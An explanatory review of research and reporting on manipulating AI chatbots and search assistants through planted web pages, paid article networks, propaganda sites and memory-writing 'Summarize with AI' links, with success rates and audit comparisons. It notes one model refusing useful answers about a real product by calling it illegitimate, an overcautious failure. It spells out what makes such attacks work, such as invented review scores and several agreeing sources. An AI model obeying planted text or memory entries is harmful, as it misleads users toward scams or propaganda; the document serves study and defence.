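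The number of different sources mattered most. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, one planted source succeeded 39% of the time, two agreeing sources 55% and three 77%. Repeating the same official-looking source brought no clear gain. When there were three planted sources, where they appeared in the results made no significant difference. An attacker promoting Pennick would therefore do better with a review, a news item and a forum post than with three copies of one review.

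Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini were the most resistant models, but they behaved differently. Claude often remarked that the planted results looked coordinated and used the other results to answer. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question, and the researchers think it relied mainly on what it had learned in training. If so, it should do badly on subjects too new to be in its training data, and a small follow-up test is consistent with this. The researchers asked for add-ons for OpenClaw, a recent AI agent, and planted three sources recommending an add-on that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed it in all ten cases and gave the command to install it.

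Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the fake add-on every time, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases with clean search results. In eight of them, it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate. A company selling a real but little-known product could lose customers this way.

Instructions to check sources and watch for manipulation reduced the attacks' overall success rate from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

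### Rewriting a page until it wins

These tests used planted text as first written or after minor editing. A business could instead keep changing its own page and checking what a chatbot recommends. Caville, Kayser and colleagues automated this process for travel and restaurant recommendations in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026). They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for a shortlist of restaurants, wildlife tours, hotels or vegan pizza places in a named city, and saved the web pages the models found. An attacking model then edited a saved copy of one page to promote a real business that was missing from the shortlist or, in one case, at the bottom of it. After each edit, the team gave the recommending model all the saved pages again and told the attacking model where the business now ranked. The attacking model had up to 20 tries.

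The business ranked first in 62 of 124 trials (50%). That total includes a second round, which used only techniques that had done well in the first. In the first round, which tested all 23 techniques, the rate was 43%. Without any edits, the business never ranked first in 160 repeated runs.

The successful edits usually worked again in a new session with the same pages. Haiku put the business first in 94% of these repeats and Sonnet in 58%. Edits developed on Haiku worked only about 20% of the time on Sonnet, so testing only on the cheaper model would not have shown which edits work on Sonnet.

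Plain claims worked better than commands. Visible claims and ready-made rankings put the attacker's choice first in 10 of 12 first-round trials, while visible commands did so in 2 of 12. In one trial, the attacker hid claims in the link titles of a tour company's page. General praise got the company an honourable mention. Invented review scores, in the same format as those the model had cited for rival companies, moved it to second place, and the model wrote that it "markets itself as" top-rated. When the attacker repeated the claim across many links, the company dropped off the list. When the attacker went back to fewer links, the company came first and the model presented the invented score as fact.

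Retrying probably explains part of the difference between SIREN's results for Sonnet 5 and the 0% for Sonnet 4.6 in the endorsement study, although the models and tasks also differed. None of Sonnet 5's 46 first-round trials succeeded on the first try, but 26% had succeeded by the twentieth. A real business would get feedback much more slowly, since it would have to wait for the search tool to pick up each new version of the page, and the other search results might change in the meantime.

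Caville and colleagues started from pages that the model had already found, so their rates don't reflect the difficulty of getting a page found. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, warn against ranking attacks by rates measured at different stages. They cite an experiment in which an attack succeeded for 91% of targets at retrieval, 62.5% after reranking and 48% in the final answer.

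### Preferences among search results

AI overviews, the summaries that search engines show above their links, often cite only a few sources. Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, tested whether models consistently favour certain snippets. He built a simple overview system with OpenAI models and gave it 90 product searches. For each search, the system had to cite three of the seven to ten results. He ran every search seven times with changes such as reordered results, swapped web addresses, a reworded prompt or a different model.

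Smirnov found that in 48 of the 90 searches (53%), the system cited at least one snippet all seven times. If it had chosen three of the seven snippets at random each time, the probability of citing a given snippet every time would be (3/7)^7, or about 0.27%, and at least one snippet would be cited every time in roughly 2% of searches.

The choices weren't random, but the model may just have been picking the most useful results. In a search for Starbucks gift cards, it cited a Best Buy page and an Amazon page every time, and Starbucks' own page only twice. Smirnov sees this as a preference for resellers, but the Starbucks snippet was mostly stray text about picture carousels, while the other two described the product.

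Smirnov then trained a small model to rewrite snippets so that the system would cite them. Training failed until the model's input included the competing snippets as well as the one it was rewriting. Lengthening a snippet was an easy way to get it cited, but search engines limit snippet length. These experiments used a simulation, and in most of them GPT-4.1-nano chose the sources, so they don't measure how easily anyone could manipulate Google's AI Overviews.

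### Tests on live products

In the earliest of these tests on commercial search tools, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2024) published pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between them and real cameras from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time. After they added a hidden command in tiny white text, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras.

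The researchers tested the live version of Copilot, but they told it to look for the invented cameras on their own website because their new pages would not have ranked in an ordinary search. A smaller test needed no such instruction because the team's GitHub page already ranked highly in searches for their laboratory. They added a footnote to that page claiming it was the only reliable source about the lab. Perplexity, another AI search tool, repeated the claim when asked an ordinary question about the lab, and both Perplexity and Copilot often failed to cite the lab's main website.

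Nestaas and colleagues also had several sellers attack at once. Each seller did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but when they all attacked, they all got fewer recommendations than if nobody had. Claude 3 Opus, which they tested through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks.

Hidden commands had almost no effect on the 13 models in the 2026 endorsement study. The two studies differ in too many ways to measure how much models have improved, but sellers probably can't rely on white text today.

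The strongest evidence of resistance comes from Chen, Hong and colleagues. They collected 1,000 spam pages that had reached Google's top 50 results through tricks such as stuffing pages with keywords or showing search engines a different page from the one users see. They then entered the same search terms into nine AI search tools, three times each. An attack succeeded if the spam page ended up among the answer's references. On average, 15.7% of attempts ended before the tool searched, 98.2% of the rest failed because the search didn't return the page, and 85.2% of those still left failed because the answer didn't cite it. Altogether the success rate was

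(1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.22%, which is how the paper arrives at its figure of 99.78% blocked.

Much of this blocking may not have come from detecting spam. The researchers chose the pages because Google ranked them highly, so a tool that used another search engine might never have found them. ChatGPT stopped 75.8% of attempts by not searching, but in more than two-thirds of those cases it had mistaken the search terms for a statement. When a spam page did appear in Perplexity's search results, Perplexity cited it 35% of the time. The ChatGPT and Gemini models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5, were already old at the time.

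A test of current products was less reassuring. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. Small brands were affected most.

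These percentages are far above 0.22%, but they aren't directly comparable, because Chen, Hong and colleagues followed one known spam page at a time, while Podqi counted any answer that contained at least one risky site. Because there are so many scammers, shoppers can encounter scams regularly even if each scammer has very little chance of reaching them. Podqi's test also doesn't show whether the sites' owners were trying to influence chatbots or the sites simply ranked well in ordinary search.

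### Whether optimisation advice works

Agencies that sell generative engine optimisation often advise clients to write in a more authoritative tone or to add statistics and citations. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested such advice on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering shopping, video games, books, news, debates and general web questions. They measured how much earlier a model cited a document after the rewrite:

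gain = citation position before − citation position after

Most of the methods had little or no effect. Moving a document higher in the list given to the model, which is the aim of ordinary search engine optimisation, helped much more. The gains also shrank as more competing documents adopted the same method, which is hard to avoid because only one document can be cited first.

Position made no significant difference in the endorsement study. Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. Puerto and colleagues measured the order of citations, which may partly follow the order of the documents. The endorsement study tested whether a model would accept a claim made by three planted sources, and the model could read all three wherever they appeared.

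Formatting advice looks equally uncertain. Chen, Hong and colleagues put 450 test pages online, 50 for each of nine versions, and told AI search tools to recommend products from them. If the version made no difference, each would make up about 11% of the pages retrieved. On Perplexity, pages with shorter paragraphs made up 28% and unmodified pages 7%. On STORM, unmodified pages did better, with 14% against 10% for pages with shorter paragraphs.

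On product listings, general rewrites similarly improved rankings a little, and text tested on the target model improved them more. Honest rewriting also has fewer options. Puerto and colleagues improved how documents presented their content, while the attackers in SIREN could invent review scores. A seller who follows general advice and sticks to the truth should expect much less than SIREN's 50%.

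### A hot-dog-eating champion

The best-known test on live products is a hoax by Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist. In February 2026 he spent about 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and published it on his personal website. He ranked himself first, based on an imaginary 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship. The other names were a mix of invented people and real journalists who had agreed to take part, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says the site doesn't get much traffic.

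Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking as fact, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Germain writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the trick is so easy a child could do it.

The hoax still worked on AI Overviews on February 24, according to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026). A day later, an anonymous commenter on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) posted an answer from the chatbot Grok, which called the hoax article "deliberately fake" and explained the experiment. Asking a chatbot the same question now would be a poor test of whether Google or OpenAI has fixed the weakness, because any search tool can now find plenty of news coverage that contradicts the original article, and a new hoax would have no such coverage.

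Germain had chosen the easiest kind of target. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line. Nobody had written about hot-dog-eating technology journalists, so a search on the subject had little else to return. Nothing in a model's training would have contradicted Germain's article, and no rival claimed the title. In terms of the two conditions, the article was almost certain to reach the model, and the model had little reason to reject it. Such gaps, known as data voids, also occur in political news.

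Sol Azteca was a harder case because the restaurant was invented but the subject was real. The planted sentence had to appear on a page that the agent would fetch anyway, and the report also included real restaurants. Displacing an established favourite is harder still, and one test on one silly question can't show how often a blog post would succeed.

Printers are a widely covered subject, but an employee of Pennick can look for printer questions that hardly anyone has answered. While thousands of pages address "Which printer is more reliable?", there may be very few on "Which printer is best for waterproof jam-jar labels?", and a company could write several more in an afternoon.

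## Audits of chatbots for planted propaganda

A website can create a data void in political news by inventing a story. If the story is about a minor Ukrainian official, days may pass before anyone publishes a correction, and some false stories are never corrected. Several groups have tested whether chatbots repeat such stories, especially those from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites whose pages appear in Common Crawl. The groups tested real products on false stories already on the live web, so they didn't have to simulate an attack. However, they could see only the chatbots' answers, not what the models had retrieved or learned.

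### The Pravda network

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first identified the network in February 2024. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea owned by the web developer Yevgeny Shevchenko. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 150 of them in early 2025. According to its report *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the sites produce nothing original and republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages.

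The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. NewsGuard's later figure for 2025 was 6.3 million.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's content is probably meant for machines, because hardly any people read it. One of its English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT. Its 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

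This evidence is suggestive at best. The network repeats some of Dougan's stories, but Viginum names Shevchenko's company as its operator. A cheap automated network that tried and failed to attract readers would have just as few visitors. The network also launched in April 2022, months before ChatGPT, so its original purpose was probably not to influence chatbots. Chatbots can still fetch its pages, whatever that purpose was. The pages can also reach chatbots indirectly through Wikipedia, where DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found contributors citing them as sources.

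### Two audits from spring 2025

NewsGuard published its audit of ten chatbots in March 2025. On April 22, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four of the same products and found a much lower rate (*LLMs grooming or data voids*, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok |
| Claims tested | 15 that the network had spread | 13: five from NewsGuard, three well known, five narrow ones modelled on the network's stories |
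| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious versions of each | Neutral yes-or-no questions, plus a request for sources |
| Language | English in the published examples | English |
| Replies | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating | Stating the claim as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| Replies that repeated a claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Replies that linked to the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

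NewsGuard wrote leading prompts that treated the claim as true and requested details. In its malicious prompts, it asked the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes adding instructions for getting around the chatbot's safety rules. The chatbots refuted the claim in 48.2% of replies and gave no real answer in 18.2%.

The two audits disagree much more about repeated claims than about links. NewsGuard counted 151 replies that repeated a false claim and 56 that linked to the network's false stories, and some of those 56 refuted the story. So at least 95 of the false replies didn't link to those stories. Some came from the two chatbots that don't show sources. Others may have drawn on the state media and influencers that the network copies from. NewsGuard's "33 percent" therefore measures how often chatbots repeated stories the network had carried, not how often they did so because of the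 network.

### How much the prompts explain

The choice of topics explains very little of the gap. Three of the 13 questions Alyukov and colleagues asked were about claims that major news outlets had thoroughly debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Even if all 21 false replies in their study had come from the other ten questions, the rate on those would have been 21 in 320, or 6.6%.

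The wording of the prompts could explain nearly all of the 33.6%, but NewsGuard's report does not break that figure down by type of prompt. A later NewsGuard audit, *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026), gives such a breakdown for one chatbot, which it tested on ten false claims about the war in Iran.

| Prompt | English | French |
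|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | 10% |
| Leading | 60% | 70% |
| Malicious | 80% | 90% |
| All | 50% | 57% |

If the 151 false replies from 2025 had split in the same proportions as Le Chat's English ones, about ten would have come from the 150 neutral prompts, a rate of 6.7%, which is almost the same as the 6.6% above. The close match is partly luck, because each figure for Le Chat comes from only ten prompts, which were asked a year later and concerned a different war. One of NewsGuard's examples suggests a higher neutral rate. When it asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots said yes. NewsGuard's stricter scoring and its six additional chatbots may explain the rest of the gap.

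The malicious prompts shouldn't count as evidence of poisoning. A chatbot that writes a fake news story on request is failing to refuse, which it could do even if the Pravda network had never existed. Leading prompts are harder to interpret. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of ten chatbots treated the ban as real, though it never happened. Some cited the network's articles, but a model may also accept a false premise without drawing on any source.

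### Data voids and the links

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, shows where the 34 links appeared:

| Questions | Replies | Replies linking to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Three well-known claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five claims from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Five narrow claims modelled on the network's stories | 160 | 20 |

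Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful "grooming" of the models would have produced links across all kinds of questions. This doesn't follow if the planted text works through search, because a planted page should surface first on topics that few other pages cover. Lawfare similarly argues that disinformation can exploit these data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this on purpose, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it republishes everything regardless of what other media have covered. Their argument about intent is reasonable, but the user gets the same link whether or not the network targeted the void.

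The sample is also effectively smaller than the total number of replies, because each chatbot answered each question eight times, usually in much the same way. All 34 replies that linked to the network came from five of the 52 pairings of a question with a chatbot. Copilot linked to it in all eight replies to three questions and in four of eight replies to a fourth, and Grok did so in six of eight replies to a fifth. ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to it.

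Data voids explain the links to the network better than they explain the false replies. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false replies, and none of its 14 linked to the network. Across all the chatbots, only four false replies used such a link as support. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out that the models made some answers up. Most replies with a link disputed the claim, though ten of them presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly described the site as known for disinformation.

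### Later audits

NewsGuard also runs a regular audit of false news claims of all kinds. Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims* reports that the share of replies repeating false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among replies that answered, the share rose from 26% to 35%, which is less than the doubling in the headline. Correct refutations must also have risen, from 51% to 65% of all replies. By January 2026, the share of replies repeating false claims had fallen to just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

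Claude may have become more likely to repeat pro-Kremlin claims, but the samples are small. In *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) found that in April 2026 it repeated such claims in three of 20 replies (15%) to neutral and leading prompts, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier NewsGuard audits, it had cited such media in 4% of replies to similar prompts. With malicious prompts included, Claude gave five false replies out of 30 in April 2026, compared with three out of 45 on the network's claims in May 2025, a difference that could easily be chance.

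The best 2026 audit compares chatbots with ordinary search. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard put 30 English questions to six chatbots in July, asking one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots refuted the false story about three-quarters of the time. They left a false story unchallenged less often than ordinary search, which was counted as failing when every relevant link on the results page repeated the story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and ordinary search. Google's summaries refuted most of the stories, while Bing's failed on most.

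Much of the increase from 48% in March 2025 to three-quarters in NPR's test may be because NPR used no malicious prompts. If the chatbots in the earlier audit had refuted none of the malicious prompts, they would have refuted 217 of the other 300, or 72%. NPR also left out Le Chat, which had done badly elsewhere. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, which is probably true and applies to nearly all of these audits.

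Demos, a British think tank, found a similar share of refutations to NewsGuard's in 2025. It took 50 stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human-rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company. The claims it chose were lurid, such as that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products, and might have been easier to recognise as false. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that five models rejected or refuted the claims in 52% of replies. Another 16.6% of replies endorsed the propaganda or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. In 30.9%, the models discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a model that OpenAI had since retired and had never offered in ChatGPT.

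Some audits count only the sources a chatbot cites. In March 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found that 57% of replies about global conflicts cited state-aligned media, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). A chatbot may cite a state outlet just to report what that government says, so this figure can't be compared with rates of false answers.

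These audits show no clear trend. The claims change with each audit because they follow the news, and old claims make poor retests once fact-checks of them are available. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported on an informal retest of two of NewsGuard's questions, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checks. By then, NewsGuard and others had published fact-checks of those stories. However, Marc Faddoul of the nonprofit AI Forensics told NewsGuard that articles exposing the network could raise its sites in search rankings by linking to them.

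### Other languages

Most of these audits used English, the language with the most fact-checks. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in seven languages in early 2025, and the chatbots did worst in Russian and Chinese. NewsGuard blames their reliance on state-controlled and lower-quality sources in those languages.

The evidence for smaller languages is thin. In Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), Latvian journalists asked five free chatbots four provocative questions in Latvian and Russian. Four of the chatbots referred to Kremlin propaganda sources, Grok most often. The journalists rated Gemini the most neutral, although it gave the most false answers in Alyukov and colleagues' audit. The two results are compatible because Re:Baltica looked at sources, and Gemini's false answers in the audit did not link to the network.

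In June 2026, the Institute of the Estonian Language ran a much larger test, asking 60 models 75 questions in three languages about 14 Russian propaganda themes. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models* reports that Anthropic's models scored highest, led by Claude Fable 5 with 95.2, and that Mistral's finished in the bottom third. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the answers, which might have favoured Anthropic's models, though disinformation experts checked its grading. Some themes were also less clear-cut than others. *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* (Desmarais, 2026) lists the claim that NATO broke a promise not to expand east as one of the themes, but historians still disagree about what Western leaders promised.

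### Telling search from training

The Estonian models had no access to the web, so their errors must have come from training or from the wording of the questions. But a low score is not evidence of planted text, because a model can learn Kremlin arguments about NATO from the many ordinary books and articles that contain them.

The chatbots in most other audits could search, and whether they did was often left to the model. If one repeats a false story without citing anything, the story may have come from a page it retrieved but didn't cite, from its training data, or from the premise of the question. A link doesn't prove where the story came from either, since a model can start from something it learned in training and then find a page that agrees.

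Dates sometimes help show whether a chatbot's answer came from search or from training. One chatbot attributed the effigy story to an article from February 20, 2025, only weeks before NewsGuard published its results. A model takes far longer than that to train and release, so search is the likely source. Quick changes in behaviour also point to search. The Decoder reports that in March 2025 Copilot switched from quoting the network's sites to citing its posts on VK, a Russian social network. The switch can't have been complete, because Alyukov and colleagues still found Copilot linking to the sites in 28 of 104 replies that April.

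An auditor could separate the causes with a few extra runs:

- Ask the same question with search switched off. If the false answer disappears, it probably depended on fetched pages.
- Block the network's sites but leave search on. If the answer survives, other copies of the story are enough to produce it.
- Ask in the same words about an event that the auditor has just invented. If the chatbot confirms that too, the wording is at fault.
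- Ask every day, starting before a page appears. A change within days, with the same model, suggests search. A change that arrives with a new model and persists without search suggests training.

Neither of the two 2025 audits included these controls. The first control is imperfect, because turning off search changes a model's sources but may also make it guess or refuse more often.

The cleanest test of the network's effect through training would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data contained its pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the network's domains, along with others under EU sanctions, but it has no matching model trained on the unfiltered data. Even a comparison between two such models would not measure the effect of the stories themselves, since the same claims also appear on the sites that the network copies.

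Researchers can test the effect of retrieval by giving a model the documents directly. Li and colleagues did this with state-media articles and found that the model's answers differed more across languages, especially when the articles came from outlets aimed at foreign audiences.

### State-funded articles about Israel

In August 2026, reporters found a state-funded campaign whose funding was much better documented. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank, but its unsigned articles come from Piro, a New York media company. Piro has registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a US law that requires agents of foreign governments to disclose their work. The Jerusalem Post found through that registration that Piro works for Havas Media Germany, which acts for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency.

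The articles are also on file with the US Justice Department. One of them, received on August 7, is the Hanover Institute's *Foreign Funding, Protests, or Size* (2026). It compares 20 American campuses and concludes that antisemitic incidents track only one of three commonly blamed factors. The Guardian investigation *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* reports that the institute's website once said it had no external funding and later added that this "was true when it was written".

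Another filing, Econora's *The Business Case for Israel* (2026), comes from a website run by Clock Tower X, the company of former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale. In it, Econora asks readers to judge Israel as an investment rather than by the headlines.

The evidence that these sites target chatbots is stronger for Clock Tower X than for the Hanover Institute. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reports that Clock Tower X's contract calls for "results on GPT conversations", and that Parscale confirmed he was using websites to influence search engines and chatbots. He said his filings disclose all of it. The same aim can only be inferred for the Hanover Institute, though the inference is reasonable. CTech reports that the site's builder, a startup called Res, sells help with how companies appear in AI answers, and that some titles resemble questions to a chatbot, such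 as "Is there a starvation policy in Gaza?". Piro's co-founder told Politico, as quoted in Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, that the agency's job was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record.

The documents put the budget for Piro's campaign at $100,000, and the Guardian puts the wider effort at tens of millions of dollars. The spending shows how much the sponsor hoped to achieve, but not whether any chatbot changed its answers. The closest thing to a test came from Clock Tower X. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how its team built nine websites, then a simulated AI platform to see whether the platform would draw on those sites. The team could only imitate the search index and ranking rules that a real chatbot uses.

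Gaza is one of the most heavily covered subjects, so an article on starvation there competes with thousands of others. Chatbots did not link to the Pravda network on well-known claims. The institute may have a better chance with a comparison of 20 campuses, which is a narrower subject.

An audit that looks for false claims could miss the effect, because if Piro's articles are accurate, a chatbot could repeat only true statements from them and still give a one-sided answer. A better test would count how often chatbots cite the sites and compare the slant of their answers before and after publication. The Justice Department's files would make this fairly easy for articles not yet published, because they preserve the text of each article and the date it arrived.

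## Reports of commercial and criminal campaigns

Businesses also pay for articles aimed at chatbots to sell products such as bicycles and liver pills. In China, generative engine optimization (GEO) agencies openly offer to write promotional articles and publish them on platforms that AI assistants search. The most systematic study of a real campaign so far is *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which traced one such operation from the accounts that posted the articles to the answers of nine assistants.

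### A network of paid articles

The researchers ordered two articles about an invented company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them, one on the video platform Bilibili and one on the news platform 360kuai. Because every paid article has to name its client, they used a program to search the accounts' other titles for brands too obscure for ordinary users to write about often. They then searched Bilibili, 360kuai and Baidu's publishing platform, Baijiahao, for other accounts that named the same brands.

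They counted an account as part of the network if it had posted since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signs of coordination: promoting several clients, using the same copied titles about a client as another account, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They repeated the search from each new batch of accounts until they found few more.

This produced 3,755 accounts. The team collected the articles from 1,985 of them and classified 466,357 articles as paid placements, but is certain of payment only for the two it bought. About 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title, and software inferred that the rest were paid from their wording or the account's history. A human reviewer agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

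The test of the rule for accounts is less convincing. Of 72 accounts, the reviewer judged 65 to be part of the network and seven to be ordinary. The rule accepted 60 of the 65 network accounts, but also five of the seven ordinary ones. Tang and colleagues report a precision of 92%, but a rule that accepted all 72 accounts would have scored 90%.

The timing of the posts is better evidence of coordination. For the median lesser-known client on Bilibili, accounts posted about the client in the same week as another account in 61.5% of their active weeks, compared with 29.4% when the researchers shifted the dates at random. Excluding accounts that qualified only through same-day posting did not weaken the result. Of the Bilibili titles that reappeared on Baijiahao, 49% did so within an hour.

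Ordinary goods and services made up 96% of the placements for lesser-known clients. Consumer goods accounted for 36%, health products for 17% and financial services for 14%. GEO vendors also used the network. Since 2025, its accounts have published 2,628 articles with titles advertising GEO.

The vendors advertise the articles as a way to appear in AI answers. This is better evidence that the articles are meant for machines than their tiny audience, which doesn't prove it here or for the Pravda network. The median Bilibili account in the network has nine followers. As Chinese assistants gained web search, ranked recommendation articles rose from 16% of the main Bilibili accounts' placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025. A typical title is a question about which brand of liver-support tablets is best, much as a PoisonedRAG document opens with the user's question.

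### Nine assistants and the network's clients

In October 2026 the team asked nine assistants for recommendations in nine categories where the network had clients and traced the pages the assistants cited. The table shows the share of cited pages linked to the network under three increasingly broad definitions.

| Assistant | Written by a network account | Also counting copies and matching bylines | Also counting any page that names the client |
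|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| All nine | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |

The last column includes genuine news and reviews, so it is an upper limit. Tang and colleagues conclude that all nine assistants cite the network, but for ChatGPT the only evidence is in that column. They also accessed ChatGPT and Gemini through APIs, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were well behind the current products. Baidu owns both Wenxin and Baijiahao, and Wenxin's figures are high because 27% of its citations in this test came from Baijiahao.

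A second test covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. Eight assistants named the client in 52% of 334 answers, compared with 68% for a leading brand in the same category. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without the campaigns, so the result does not justify the researchers' claim in their abstract that it "demonstrates the effectiveness" of the placements. A better comparison would be with similar brands that had bought no articles, or with the same clients before their campaigns began.

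Clients that bought more articles did not appear in more answers, either among these 14 or in a separate test of 40. Perhaps a few articles are enough. In the first test, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it and in 15% of the others. Successful placement would produce this pattern, but so would existing discussion of the brand. In the body of the paper, the researchers describe all these results as associations.

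A claim with unusual wording is easier to trace. The network's 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming one client, a bicycle maker. Many of the articles described a "one king and four queens" hierarchy of bicycle makers, with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, and Gemini repeated it from one of the network's Bilibili articles. Google AI Overviews called an established rival the king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The researchers couldn't tell which page Wenxin's claim came from, but the phrase almost certainly came from promotional text.

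Paid articles did not keep negative information out of the answers. When the researchers asked whether one client, a stock-advisory firm, was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalised it.

In March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a nonexistent product within days. This is cleaner evidence because an invented product has no existing recommendations to separate from the campaign's effect. But like the BBC hot-dog hoax, it is a single staged case and can't establish a success rate.

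GEO companies probably have the best data. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how firms such as Profound and Goodie repeatedly question live chatbots, record which brands and pages appear, and use the results to decide what to publish and where. The firms disclose few details of their methods and have a commercial interest in reporting that their service works.

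### Links that write to an assistant's memory

A company can also get a customer to deliver the planted text. In a security blog post, Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's own chatbot with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts also contain a paragraph of marketing copy.

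Many assistants save facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and add them to the model's input in later conversations. An entry stored after one click can therefore reappear in the input weeks later, when the user asks an unrelated question. Unlike a planted web page, a stored memory doesn't have to appear in the search results each time, but it affects only one user, who can find it in the settings and delete it.

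If Pennick put such a button on an article about paper jams, a reader who clicked it might get a Pennick recommendation when buying a printer the next month. Microsoft gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a finance chief clicks a button on a blog and later commits millions to the wrong cloud provider.

Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses sold security products. The researchers traced the method to free tools, including a ready-made software package promoted as a growth hack.

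These counts show that companies are trying the method, but not how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the text, or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft demonstrated that a prompt could create a memory entry for an invented website, but did not report testing whether the entry changed later answers. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and that some attacks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

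Microsoft sells protection against such links, and the post explains how to find them with its Defender product. That doesn't cast doubt on the counts, but the warning that a reader's assistant "may already be compromised" is much stronger than the counts justify.

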